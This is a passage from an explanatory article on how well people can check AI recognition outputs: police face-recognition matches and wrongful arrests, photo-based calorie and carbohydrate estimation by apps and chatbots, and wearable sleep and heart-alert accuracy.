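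The argument for removal is weakest where the checker can see that a single output is wrong. Vinas's physicians had evidence that the AI didn't use, but it was spread over 60 patients, so they could have noticed it only by keeping count. The woman who cooked the tofu can tell from a single label that the app is wrong to call it chicken. She would catch that error almost every time and would hardly ever change a correct label to a wrong one, so asking her can be worthwhile even when the app is right far more often than it is wrong.

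## Checking face recognition matches

The woman who cooked the tofu could check the app's label against her knowledge of what she had cooked, which the app didn't have. A detective with a face recognition match usually starts with only the two similar-looking photographs that the software compared. Several people may check the match before an arrest, but if they all look only at the face, they can all make the same mistake.

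### From a photograph to a list of candidates

Face recognition software does two jobs. In verification, or one-to-one matching, a person claims an identity and the software compares their face with one stored photograph, as at an airport passport gate. In a one-to-many search, the software searches a database for the face in a picture, called the probe, as when police try to identify a stranger.

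The software finds the face in the probe and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. Most search software then compares this template with the template of every face on file, gives each pair a similarity score and sorts the results.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) distinguishes two ways of using the sorted results. At a boarding gate, the system returns only faces that score above a threshold, so it may return none. Police systems have traditionally had no threshold and returned a fixed number of the most similar faces. If the person in the searched photo isn't in the database, these systems still return that many faces, and all of them are false positives.

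Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the person they want is on file in 700 of them. Even if the software ranks the right person first all 700 times, the other 300 searches will rank an innocent person first. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) links false arrests to this situation and proposes a test for it. If the top candidate has several photographs on file and the rest of them also rank near the top, the candidate is more likely to be the person in the search image than if they are scattered far down the list.

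NIST points out that a similarity score is not a probability. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others use 300 to 10,000, so a score can't be interpreted without the test results for that product.

### Why large databases produce false matches

When a system does use a threshold, its false match rate is the chance that photographs of two different people score above it. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance that a search for someone who isn't on file produces at least one false match:

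1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the false match rate is one in a million and there are a million faces on file, about 63% of searches produce at least one false match. The average is one false match per search, but some searches produce several and 37% produce none.

| Faces on file | False match rate of 1 in a million | False match rate of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
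| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 12 million | over 99.9% | 1.2% |

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that the software makes all of them. A significant minority of search products work differently, and some adjust their scores so that false matches don't become more common as the database grows. For those products, only a test of the search itself can show how often false matches occur.

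### Error rates in NIST's tests

NIST compares products by setting each to produce false positives in 3 of every 1,000 searches, then measuring how often it misses someone who is on file. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* gives the lowest miss rate as 0.12% in a search of 12 million police mugshots. By the formula above, keeping false positives to 3 in 1,000 searches of that database would require a false match rate of about one in four billion comparisons.

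That miss rate dates from about 2023, and the software has improved since. The supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claims first place in NIST's latest test with 12 million faces. It also claims over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 software in a test with visa and border photographs. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) describes a search for his own 2004 portrait among 12 million other people. Current software ranked him first even when the search used a full profile photograph from 2014. Grother expects leading software to succeed every time under certain conditions, including that the photograph is reasonably good and recent. The person must also be in the database, which police usually can't know in advance.

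Poor photographs cause both false matches and misses. Grother reports that turning the head increases both, and that tiny images, such as 32 by 24 pixels, can give two different people a high similarity score. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) notes that surveillance images tend to have the faults that make the software less accurate.

False match rates differ between demographic groups even with good photographs. NIST set thresholds so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who weren't on file gave a false match. One algorithm's rate for East Asian women was then about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. Only a small part of this difference arose because the database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women. In Britain, *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully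 Arrested* (Gould, 2026) quotes police and crime commissioners on a test of the national police database's search tool, which in some circumstances was more likely to match Black and Asian people incorrectly than white people.

These rates don't apply directly to police searches that use no score threshold, because such a search always returns false positives when the person isn't in the database, whatever their group. But software that more easily confuses people within a group will presumably give innocent candidates from that group higher scores, making a wrong match look more convincing.

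### What the people in each case saw

On 2 November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Much of what follows is an unproven allegation from his lawsuit.

According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the first officer watched the security footage and photographed the screen with his phone instead of taking a copy. The search used these photos, which were blurry and showed a face partly in shadow and turned from the camera. The complaint quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* says that Dillon appeared in a list of possible matches and that the investigator treated this as a near-certain identification. The police report gave the software's confidence as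 93%.

The investigator also checked licence-plate readers, which had no record of Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach around that date. The restaurant's manager had recognised the man as a regular customer. But the complaint says the investigator omitted important evidence in Dillon's favour from the warrant application, so whoever approved it saw a stronger case than the police had. Deputies arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later, after his lawyer showed he had been at work.

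Reason describes the match as the only evidence against Dillon. But *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) lists his case among those in which a witness also picked the wrong person from a line-up.

Their list also includes the Detroit cases of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff. In Williams's case, the search covered 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates, from which an examiner chose the ninth. A witness then picked Williams from a line-up. In Woodruff's case, the search returned an old booking photograph. Police put an old driving-licence photograph of her in a line-up, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description didn't mention a pregnancy. A detective who compared that description with Woodruff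 herself, rather than relying on the line-up photograph, could have noticed the discrepancy.

### Why a second look at the face adds little

Suppose an examiner would mistake one stranger in 1,000 for the man in a photograph. If police suspect someone because a neighbour saw his car at the scene, the examiner's agreement that he matches the photograph is strong evidence, because she would rarely accept the wrong man. But a database of a million strangers contains about 1,000 people she would accept, and the software searches for people who look like the man in the photograph. If the culprit isn't on file, the top candidate is probably one of those 1,000. Her agreement then adds little, because a check is valuable only if it provides evidence beyond the software's similarity score.

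An examiner can still reject candidates for details the software missed, such as a scar, or refuse to search with a bad photograph. Argueta and colleagues describe earlier experiments on how well people judge the candidates. Professional examiners were right about 70% of the time when they compared a probe with the eight most similar passport photographs from a database of over a million. In another experiment, better software made the task harder because the wrong candidates looked more like the probe. Longer lists also led to more false alarms and fewer correct matches. The longest list in that experiment had 100 candidates, fewer than half as many as in the Williams search.

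A line-up has the same weakness. Its other photographs, called fillers, show people police know to be innocent. In a fair line-up, an innocent suspect is no more likely to be picked than any filler. A face search makes an innocent suspect more likely to be picked than the fillers, because it finds people who closely resemble the culprit.

Argueta and colleagues tested the effect with 104 participants, mostly or entirely students. Each participant learned a face by sorting photographs of it from photographs of other people. After a minute's break, they saw a line-up of six photographs, one at a time. In most line-ups, the person they had learned was absent, and the "suspect" was the most similar other face from a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images.

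| Images searched | Picked the look-alike | Picked a filler (average for each of five) | Correctly picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 6.4% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 57.2% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 8.5% | 37.5% |

When the guilty person was in the line-up, about 54% of participants picked him. Participants were therefore between six and seven times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent look-alike from the smallest database, but only 2.7 times as likely when the look-alike came from the largest. If a suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty before the line-up, a pick raises that chance to 87% with the smallest database and 73% with the largest.

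The jump came only with the largest database, which drew on a later version of the image collection. For that part of the experiment, the researchers also replaced two of the six faces participants learned. They conclude that larger databases also make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but this evidence is weaker. Average confidence was 6.2 out of 10 with the largest database and 5.8 with the smallest, a difference that could be due to chance. All the faces belonged to Black men, so the size of the effect may differ for other groups. But real police databases are hundreds or thousands of times larger and probably contain closer look-alikes.

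### Evidence that doesn't depend on the face

Evidence is independent of the face if an innocent look-alike is no more likely to fit the evidence than any other innocent person. For example, Dillon's resemblance to the man in the restaurant didn't make him more likely to have been in Jacksonville Beach that night. If one in 10,000 innocent people on file was near the restaurant, the expected number of the examiner's 1,000 look-alikes near it would be only about 0.1.

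The police could have looked for independent evidence before arresting Dillon. The man they were looking for was collecting food ordered in advance, so the restaurant probably had an account and a payment record. Police could also have sought a warrant for Dillon's phone location, or searched for footage of the regular customer's earlier visits. Independent evidence can also be wrong, since a friend may lie about an alibi or a suspect may leave his phone at home. But its errors have different causes from those of a face search, so the two are less likely to point to the same innocent person.

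Officers also have to believe evidence that contradicts a match. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes how a casino's software matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. A police officer arrested him anyway, suspecting that he had conspired with someone at the licensing department. The officer later testified that the match had needed corroboration and that the arrest should never have happened.

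### Rules that require corroboration

Under many police rules, a match is only a lead. Detroit adopted such a rule after the Williams arrest, and the department said it also required three separate sign-offs (FOX 2 Detroit, *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*). These rules didn't prevent Woodruff's arrest. Extra sign-offs add little if every reviewer compares the same two faces, and the EU rule requiring two people to verify a match has the same limitation.

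Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams controls what evidence police need. ACLU (2024), a summary by the civil liberties group that represented him, lists two main requirements:

- Police can't hold a line-up based only on a face match. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime.
- A match combined with a line-up identification is never enough for an arrest warrant.

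According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the agreement also requires police and prosecutors to tell defence lawyers about the use of face recognition, and a federal court can enforce it for four years. Argueta and colleagues report that a 2026 Indiana law likewise bars a line-up unless there is other evidence against the suspect. Maryland requires "additional, independently obtained evidence", and ACLU of Maryland has asked the state police to make clear that a line-up held after a face recognition search doesn't count as such evidence.

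Nobody appears to have measured whether these rules reduce wrongful arrests. Argueta and colleagues think a law like Indiana's might have prevented many of the known cases, which is plausible because such a law would have stopped the line-ups. The evidence on weaker rules is discouraging. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that Angela Lipps spent about six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, 1,200 miles from her home. According to her complaint, state policy and the policy of the neighbouring force whose software produced the match already prohibited officers from relying on a match alone.

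Police in Florence, Kentucky, also had a leads-only policy when they arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, according to his complaint. He later showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his suit against the detective proceed and ruled that an uncorroborated match can't justify an arrest. Officers may take such policies more seriously if they could be held personally liable.

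These cases show only where rules failed, because arrests that rules prevented don't lead to lawsuits. The number of failures is also uncertain. Common Dreams reports at least 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States, but Fortune (2024) quotes a lawyer warning that people charged after a match and a line-up face pressure to plead guilty. The Detroit settlement requires a review of cases from 2017 to 2023, which could show how often police there made arrests without independent evidence.

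### The case for police use

Defenders of face recognition argue that critics judge it by its worst products. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the technology policy institute ITIF, reports that NIST found no detectable difference in false positives between groups for some highly accurate search algorithms. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the Security Industry Association, adds that the best-known US government systems already use some of the highest-performing software. Both papers rely on older NIST results, and newer results still show large differences for some algorithms, so they mainly support choosing software carefully.

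Defenders can also say that a search may provide the only lead when nobody recognises the culprit, and that a missed match can leave a guilty person free. Banning searches wouldn't remove human error either. In Argueta and colleagues' experiment, nearly half the participants failed to pick the right person when he was in the line-up.

This is a good argument for using a search to decide whose alibi or payment records to check first. If those records clear the person, police have lost some time and the person some privacy. But the argument does little to justify arresting someone on a match alone, which can put an innocent person in jail for months. Weighing the benefits against the harm would require figures for crimes solved and innocent people arrested per 1,000 searches, which are hard to find.

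## Recognising food from photographs

Unlike a detective with a face match, someone who photographs her own lunch usually has evidence of her own to check the app's result against. That evidence helps with only some of the app's errors, depending largely on the step at which the app went wrong.

### From a photograph to a calorie count

Rouhafzay, Rouhafzay and Jbilou (2025) reviewed 14 calorie-counting applications in *Image-based food monitoring and dietary management for patients living with diabetes*. They describe a chain of steps, each using the result of the one before. Suppose a plate holds 200 g of cooked rice at about 1.3 kcal per gram, or 260 kcal.

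1. Find the items. The software divides the picture into regions, one for each food. If half the rice lies under a curry, the app may count only the 100 g it can see and miss 130 kcal.
2. Name them. A classifier labels each region. If the "rice" is really grated cauliflower, the plate holds about 50 kcal and the app logs 260.
3. Estimate the amount. The software works out a volume, sometimes by comparing the food with a plate or fork, and converts it to a weight. An estimate that is 30% too high adds 60 g of rice, or 78 kcal.
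4. Look up the nutrients. The app matches each name to a database entry. If it picks the entry for uncooked rice, at about 3.6 kcal per gram, the same 200 g becomes 720 kcal.
5. Add up. The sum is easy, but errors from the earlier steps can cancel out.

Suppose the cook stirred a tablespoon of oil into the rice. As with the fried tofu, the app misses about 120 kcal, because the first step doesn't identify the oil as a separate region. The portion estimate would have to be wrong by 46% to cause an equally large error. If the app misses the oil and also overestimates the rice by 30%, the total is only 42 kcal too low. The calorie count then looks quite accurate, although the entry has too much carbohydrate and no oil.

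### Four apps and 102 weighed meals

In July 2026, researchers from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) presented an unusually precise test of photo apps, using a research kitchen where ingredients are weighed to a tenth of a gram. They ran standardised photographs of 102 meals through MyFitnessPal, Lose It!, Cal AI and Appediet, and compared the results with the meals' known contents.

The meals averaged 918 kcal and ranged from 592 to 1,211, epocrates reports. All four apps underestimated the calories, by an average of about 250 kcal per meal for the best app (27% of the average meal) and nearly 345 kcal for the worst (38%).

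Most of the missing energy was from fat. Each app underestimated fat by about 30 g per meal, slightly more than two tablespoons of oil. At 9 kcal per gram, that is about 270 kcal, nearly four fifths of the worst app's energy shortfall and slightly more than the best app's entire shortfall. The apps estimated carbohydrate better, two of them with no significant error.

The apps' errors in everything except carbohydrate varied a lot from meal to meal, so their makers couldn't correct them by adding a fixed amount, such as 300 kcal, to every meal. A follow-up with more than 200 other meals suggested that the apps do worst on high-fat, low-carbohydrate meals, which people on ketogenic diets eat every day.

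These results come from a conference abstract that has not been peer-reviewed. Nutritional Outlook's *Study Finds Popular AI Calorie-Tracking Apps Underestimate Meal Energy* (2026) adds that the researchers tested only four apps, on meals from one diet study. That study compared a ketogenic diet with a standard one, so some of its meals were probably higher in fat than what most people eat.

Nobody adjusted the portions either. Aaron Hengist, one of the researchers, directed his warning at people who use the apps that way (HealthDay, 2026). The test therefore measures the apps without a human check. It doesn't show how much of the shortfall a user would have corrected. Changing the portions of the listed foods would not add oil that the app never listed.

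### Right name, wrong number

An app can recognise a food correctly and still get its calories wrong. *Evaluating the Quality and Comparative Validity of Manual Food Logging* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested seven apps on 22 photographs of food and drink containing 39 components. MyFitnessPal identified 38 of them and Fastic 36, while Lose It! and FatSecret identified only 18 each. But MyFitnessPal's estimate for eggs on buttered toast was 35% too low because it left out the butter.

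The score of 38 out of 39 is also generous. When an app named a mixed dish correctly, the researchers counted all the dish's main components as correct. An app that answered "bibimbap", a Korean rice dish, got credit for six ingredients, including the chilli paste, without detecting any of them separately. Nor can the amount of each ingredient in the bowl be worked out from the name.

The apps were least accurate on mixed dishes and Asian dishes. The University of Sydney's *AI food tracking apps need improvement to address accuracy, cultural diversity* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that calorie estimates were 49% too high for beef pho, a Vietnamese noodle soup, and up to 76% too low for pearl milk tea. Each figure comes from one photograph of one dish, and the apps have changed since 2024, so these results show that large errors can happen but not how often they happen now.

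The Sydney researchers tested the database step separately by typing three-day food records into 16 apps, without image recognition. Compared with the Australian nutrition software they used as a reference, the apps on average overestimated the energy in the Western diet by about 250 kcal a day and underestimated the Asian diet by about 360 kcal a day. Li and colleagues note that most popular apps use an American food database with few Asian dishes. Some offer only one portion size for a dish, such as a standard takeaway box of pad thai.

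A user who corrects the name of a dish can therefore still get the wrong number. Joyce, Caswell and colleagues (2026) describe two more reasons for this in *Digital and Technology-Enabled Approaches in Dietary Assessment*. A database entry for a cooked dish, where one exists, often represents a typical recipe, which may contain much more or less fat than the dish on the plate. People also tend to choose a food near the top of a list, even if a better match is further down.

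### General-purpose models

Models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can go from a photograph of food to an estimate of its nutritional content in one answer. In *Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation* (2025), Fridolfsson, Sjöberg and colleagues tested 2024 versions of all three on 52 photographs of weighed food. The average error in weight was 36% for ChatGPT, 37% for Claude and 65% for Gemini. Their errors in energy were almost the same size, which suggests that estimating weight was the main difficulty.

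All three models underestimated large portions, even though the researchers had told them to compare the food with other objects in the picture. ChatGPT, for example, estimated 480 g of lentil curry as 255 g. With simpler instructions, the models had estimated a typical serving regardless of the portion's size. Some errors in identifying the food had even larger effects. Claude mistook scrambled eggs for pasta and overestimated the carbohydrate by almost 1,800%. Someone eating the eggs would have noticed that mistake immediately, but might well have accepted the estimate of 255 g for the curry.

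*Accuracy of AI-Based Nutrient Estimation from Standardized Hospital Meal Images* (2026) compared ten AI systems with ten dietitians on 15 Japanese hospital meals. The three best systems overestimated fat by 24% to 30%, whereas the apps in the NIH test missed a lot of it. The tendency to assume a typical meal may also explain these opposite errors, since hospital kitchens use less fat than average and ketogenic recipes use more.

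The same three systems came within 3% of the correct calories on average. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had selected them for their calorie accuracy on these same 15 meals, and every meal was designed to contain about 600 kcal. The figures also seem inconsistent, since an estimate with about the right carbohydrate and a quarter too much fat should have too many calories as well. An app can check for this kind of inconsistency without human help by comparing its calorie estimate with the total calculated from its own estimates of fat (9 kcal per gram), protein and carbohydrate (4 kcal per gram each).

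The dietitians saw only the photographs, yet their average error was below 5% for every nutrient. This is probably weaker evidence for expert review than it looks, because the participants included dietitians from the hospital whose nutrition staff helped to prepare the meals, and they presumably knew how its kitchen cooks. A dietitian reviewing photographs of a stranger's dinner doesn't have that advantage.

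*Image-Based Dietary Energy and Macronutrients Estimation with ChatGPT-5* (Rodríguez-Jiménez, Martín-del-Campo-Becerra and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what to ask the eater. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5 photographs of 195 dishes, first alone and then with increasing information about the ingredients.

| What the model received | Average error in energy | Average error in carbohydrate |
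|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 123 kcal | 11.7 g |
| Photograph, plus the fats, sweeteners and types of dairy and meat | 92 kcal | 10.8 g |
| Photograph, plus every ingredient and its amount | 53 kcal | 6.2 g |

Adding details that the camera can't show, such as oil, reduced the error in energy estimates by a quarter and in fat estimates by about a third, but barely changed the error in carbohydrate estimates. Asking about oil therefore helps someone counting calories but is of little use to someone counting carbohydrate, who needs to know the amounts of food.

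A real user would probably gain less than this from answering a quick question. The researchers told the model how much fat and sweetener each dish contained, whereas most people would answer "some oil". The correct answers are also uncertain for about half of the dishes, because the photographs came from users of a recipe website, who may not have followed the recipes exactly. The errors were smaller for the 25 dishes that nutritionists prepared and measured themselves, at 75 kcal with the photograph alone and 29 kcal with the full list of ingredients.

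ChatGPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the other models in these photo tests are older. Newer models may be better at naming foods and judging portions, but a photograph still doesn't show how much oil the rice has absorbed.

### A week of ordinary meals

Researchers took or selected the photographs in all of these tests. In daily life, people forget to record meals and choose the wrong entries, but they can also correct the app. In *An automated image-based dietary assessment application*, Lee, Bishop and colleagues (2025) recruited 29 people in New Zealand to record everything they ate for seven days. When users pointed their phones at their food, the app suggested matching items. Users confirmed every entry by choosing an item, and could adjust the serving with a slider.

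The recorded energy was still about 430 kcal a day, or 15%, below what the participants burned, which the researchers estimated from resting oxygen use and a wrist-worn motion sensor. The energy recorded by an established online questionnaire about the previous day's food was also 15% below this estimate. Participants may have eaten somewhat less than they burned, which would explain part of the gap, because they came from a diet trial in which people lost a little weight.

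Lee and colleagues conclude that the app and the questionnaire are comparable, but the study was too small to show that they are equally accurate. Only 19 people completed every part of it, and the true difference between the two methods could be as large as 580 kcal a day. Comparing the 15% here with the third that went missing in the NIH test doesn't show that users' corrections improved accuracy, because the apps, the meals and the methods of measuring error were all different.

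The participants' complaints are more useful to a designer. Fourteen of the 29 said their biggest frustration was that the database lacked the exact food they had eaten, while seven named incorrect recognition. Participants found it hard to judge servings in grams and preferred units such as "1 medium apple". They also often forgot to photograph their food before eating it.

The app didn't store any pictures, so a user who wondered in the evening whether she had eaten 150 or 250 g of rice had no photograph to check, and neither did the researchers. An app that expects people to correct entries later should keep the photographs, if they agree.

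### Which errors the eater can see

People can usually tell when software has misidentified their food, because they know whether they ate eggs or pasta and whether their cola was sugar-free. The main exceptions are dishes that somebody else has minced, blended or covered in sauce. For example, someone eating a canteen patty may not know whether it is beef or soya.

She is much worse at judging weight. Joyce and colleagues distinguish this from poor memory, because people misjudge volumes and weights even when the food is in front of them. If the app asks her to confirm "180 g", she will probably accept it because she has little reason to prefer another number. She can answer better if asked about something she can count or compare, such as whether she ate one egg or two, or whether the bowl was as full as yesterday, though using a kitchen scale is better still.

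A bad database match is hard to notice because the entry can look right. "Rice, 200 g" may correctly describe what a user ate, even if the app has used the figures for uncooked rice. The user would have to know roughly how many calories cooked rice contains to see that 720 calories is too many. The company can find this kind of error more easily, by using a rule that flags improbable values or by auditing the most common foods.

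A user who cooked the meal at home knows that she used oil and can estimate the number of spoonfuls. In a restaurant, she can't tell one tablespoon from three, so asking her to approve the app's guess doesn't make it more reliable. The restaurant's data would be better evidence. Menu-Match, one of the applications that Rouhafzay and colleagues reviewed, matches photographs to items on a menu. If there is no such data, the app could show a range instead of a single number.

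epocrates advises clinicians to treat the intake that a photo app reports as a minimum. That is sensible for the four apps in the NIH test. It may not hold for low-fat cooking, given that the systems in the Japanese test put too much fat into hospital meals.

A user can't correct an entry that doesn't exist, and Joyce and colleagues report that people often forget snacks, drinks and condiments. Prompting the user with "Anything to drink, or any dressing?" may catch an omission that a request to confirm the listed items would miss.

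### The same error in a diary and in an insulin dose

Errors in a food diary can make a trend harder to see. Suppose the app is wrong by about 78 kcal at each of the 21 meals in a week, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. These errors mostly cancel out, and the typical error in the weekly average is only about 17 kcal per meal. If the app instead underestimates every meal by the same amount, the totals are wrong, but the user can still see whether she is eating more or less than last month.

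Errors that depend on the type of food are worse. Someone who switches to a ketogenic diet might see her recorded calories fall only because the app misses more of the fat. Even then, she has weeks to notice that her weight isn't changing in line with her recorded calories.

An error in a carbohydrate estimate must be caught quickly if the estimate is used to set an insulin dose. People with type 1 diabetes often estimate the carbohydrate in a meal to decide how much insulin to take. Suppose a woman needs one unit for every 10 g of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers her blood glucose by 50 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre of blood). If an app that estimates carbohydrate from photographs reports 30 g too much, she takes three extra units, which lower her glucose by 150 mg/dL more than she intended. If the right dose would have left her at 120 mg/dL, the extra insulin could take her far below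 70, the usual threshold for low blood glucose. She could lose consciousness if she didn't eat some sugar in time. These figures are illustrative and unsuitable for choosing a dose, because both ratios differ from person to person.

If the app underestimates the carbohydrate by 30 g, her glucose ends up about 150 mg/dL too high. This is harmful if it happens often, but the danger usually develops more slowly, and she can correct it with more insulin. Since an overestimate can do more immediate harm, a dosing app should be quicker to ask for a check when its estimate may be too high.

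The errors that matter also change. The table uses the same illustrative ratio of one unit per 10 g:

| Error in the app's entry | Energy | Carbohydrate | Insulin | Can the eater tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar-free cola (330 ml) logged as ordinary cola | +140 kcal | +35 g | +3.5 units | Yes |
| Cauliflower logged as rice (200 g) | +210 kcal | +46 g | +4.6 units | Yes |
| Rice portion 30% too high | +78 kcal | +17 g | +1.7 units | Poorly |
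| Tablespoon of restaurant oil missed | −120 kcal | 0 g | None | Hardly at all |

The missed oil matters more to a dieter than the extra rice, but it adds no carbohydrate (although fat can delay the rise in glucose after a meal). Misidentifying the sugar-free cola is a moderate error in a food diary, but it is dangerous if the estimate is used to calculate an insulin dose. The eater can correct this error with certainty.

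Estimates from photographs alone are still too rough to determine an insulin dose. Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues measured an average carbohydrate error of 11.7 g, which would change the dose by about 1.2 units and glucose by nearly 60 mg/dL, in either direction. For the quarter of dishes with the most carbohydrate, the average error was 18 g, which would change glucose by about 90 mg/dL. Software designed to count carbohydrate has not clearly done better. Fridolfsson and colleagues cite an average error of 12 g for GoCARB, an older app for people with diabetes.

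The models do much better when somebody has weighed the food. Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, typed in descriptions of 124 meals with exact weights, such as 80 g of wholewheat pasta with 10 g of olive oil. ChatGPT-5 came within 10 g of the clinicians' carbohydrate figure for 98% of the meals, with an average error of 2.7 g. The other three models came within 10 g for 89% to 91%.

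The two studies used different meals, but the difference in their results suggests that most of the carbohydrate error in a photo estimate comes from recognising and measuring the food, and little from looking up its carbohydrate content and doing the arithmetic. A kitchen scale may therefore help more than a better model. Weighing the food doesn't make every model safe, though. Even with exact weights, Claude 4 Sonnet was wrong by more than 10 g in 46% of cases for meals with more than 50 g of carbohydrate, compared with 4% for ChatGPT.

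Researchers have nevertheless begun to use food photographs to recommend insulin doses. *A Hybrid CNN–MLLM Architecture for Image-Based Nutrition Estimation* describes a system in which one model identifies the type of meal, Gemini estimates the amount, and the software then recommends a dose. The best classifier identified the type of meal correctly about 95% of the time, but that figure does not cover the grams of carbohydrate, which determine the dose. The system allows for advice from clinicians.

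When an app estimates the carbohydrate in a photographed meal and suggests an insulin dose, the person about to eat has to check the estimate before she takes the dose, so the app has to show her something she can judge. If it displays only "91 g, 9.1 units", she has to redo the whole estimate to find a mistake. If it lists 56 g for the rice and 35 g for the cola, she can weigh the rice and will see immediately that the app has counted sugar in a sugar-free drink.

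## Recognising health events from worn sensors

Some reports from a worn sensor are hard for the wearer to check. A woman about to inject insulin can look at her glass to see which cola she poured, but she can't look at anything to confirm her watch's report of 46 minutes of deep sleep or an irregular heartbeat at four in the morning. She knows whether she went for a run, and she can check for high blood pressure with a cuff, but she has nothing at home that measures deep sleep.

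### From light and movement to an event

Watches estimate exercise, sleep and blood pressure from indirect measurements. *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main sensors. An optical sensor shines light into the skin and measures how the returning light changes as each heartbeat pushes blood through the vessels. An accelerometer measures movement. Some devices also measure skin temperature, such as the ring worn by elite swimmers in *The Influence of Sleep and Autonomic Recovery on Performance in World-Class Swimmers*. Skin on the fingers tends to warm as a person falls asleep, though it also warms in a hot room.

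Software splits these signals into short segments and looks for patterns that accompanied known events in its training data. According to *Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety*, people usually move less when they fall asleep, even less in deep sleep, and in most cases not at all in REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. Their heart rate also falls, and the time between beats varies more.

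The inference can fail even when the sensors work perfectly. Someone lying still with a book moves about as little as someone asleep, and *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* reports that wearables generally overestimate sleep for this reason.

| Output | Main evidence | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Rhythmic movement and a faster pulse | The wearer's memory |
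| Sleep stages | Stillness, pulse rate and its variation | A sleep laboratory |
| Irregular heart rhythm | Uneven gaps between pulses | An electrocardiogram (ECG) |
| Possible high blood pressure | Shape of the pulse waves over several weeks | Repeated cuff readings |

Exercise is the easiest of these to check. A watch may miss a walk because the wearer was pushing a pram, which keeps her wrist still, or log a run because she was playing the drums. She can correct either mistake with certainty, if the app makes it convenient. But she can only confirm part of the entry, such as that she cycled for 40 minutes, but not whether she burned 310 kcal. *Determining a Likely Mechanism of Missingness in Repeated Measures Sleep Data* reports that Garmin watches count steps very accurately but are less consistent on distance, heart rate and energy.

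### Sleep stages against laboratory recordings

People often can't accurately recall when they fell asleep or woke in the night, let alone which stage of sleep they were in. Sleep laboratories record brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone, and a technician uses these recordings to assign a sleep stage to each 30-second period of the night.

Schyvens and colleagues compared six wrist-worn trackers with laboratory sleep recordings. Their 62 participants each spent one night in a laboratory in Antwerp, wearing two to four of the devices. All six devices detected more than 90% of participants' sleep time, but only 29% to 52% of their time awake.

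The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because people are asleep for most of the night. The participants with usable Apple Watch data slept for about 84% of the recorded time, so a watch that labelled every minute "asleep" would have been right 84% of the time. The Apple Watch was right about 89% of the time. Researchers allow for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

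A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The devices scored between 0.21 (Garmin Vivosmart 4) and 0.53 (Apple Watch Series 8). Even the Apple Watch recognised only 51% of deep sleep and labelled most of the rest as light sleep. On average it reported 46 minutes of deep sleep, compared with 71 minutes measured in the laboratory.

The Apple Watch results come from only 20 people because data from another 15 were missing or incomplete. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables* describes a 2023 test with 75 participants in which the same watch model had a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, so the ranking of products is not reliable. Results for rings also disagree. Engadget's *The accuracy of Fitbit, Apple Watch and other sleep trackers* cites a study in which the Oura ring identified sleep stages nearly as well as a laboratory, while the review *Smart Ring in Clinical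 Medicine* gives an accuracy of 53%.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Heart rhythm and blood pressure alerts report conditions that most wearers don't have. The share of alerts that are true, called the positive predictive value, then depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the wearers:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

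Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who get an alert, and specificity is the share of people without it who don't. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and 100,000 people wear it:

| | 0.5% have the condition | 5% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 5,000 |
| True alerts | 450 | 4,500 |
| False alerts | 995 | 950 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 31% | 83% |
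| Cases missed | 50 | 500 |

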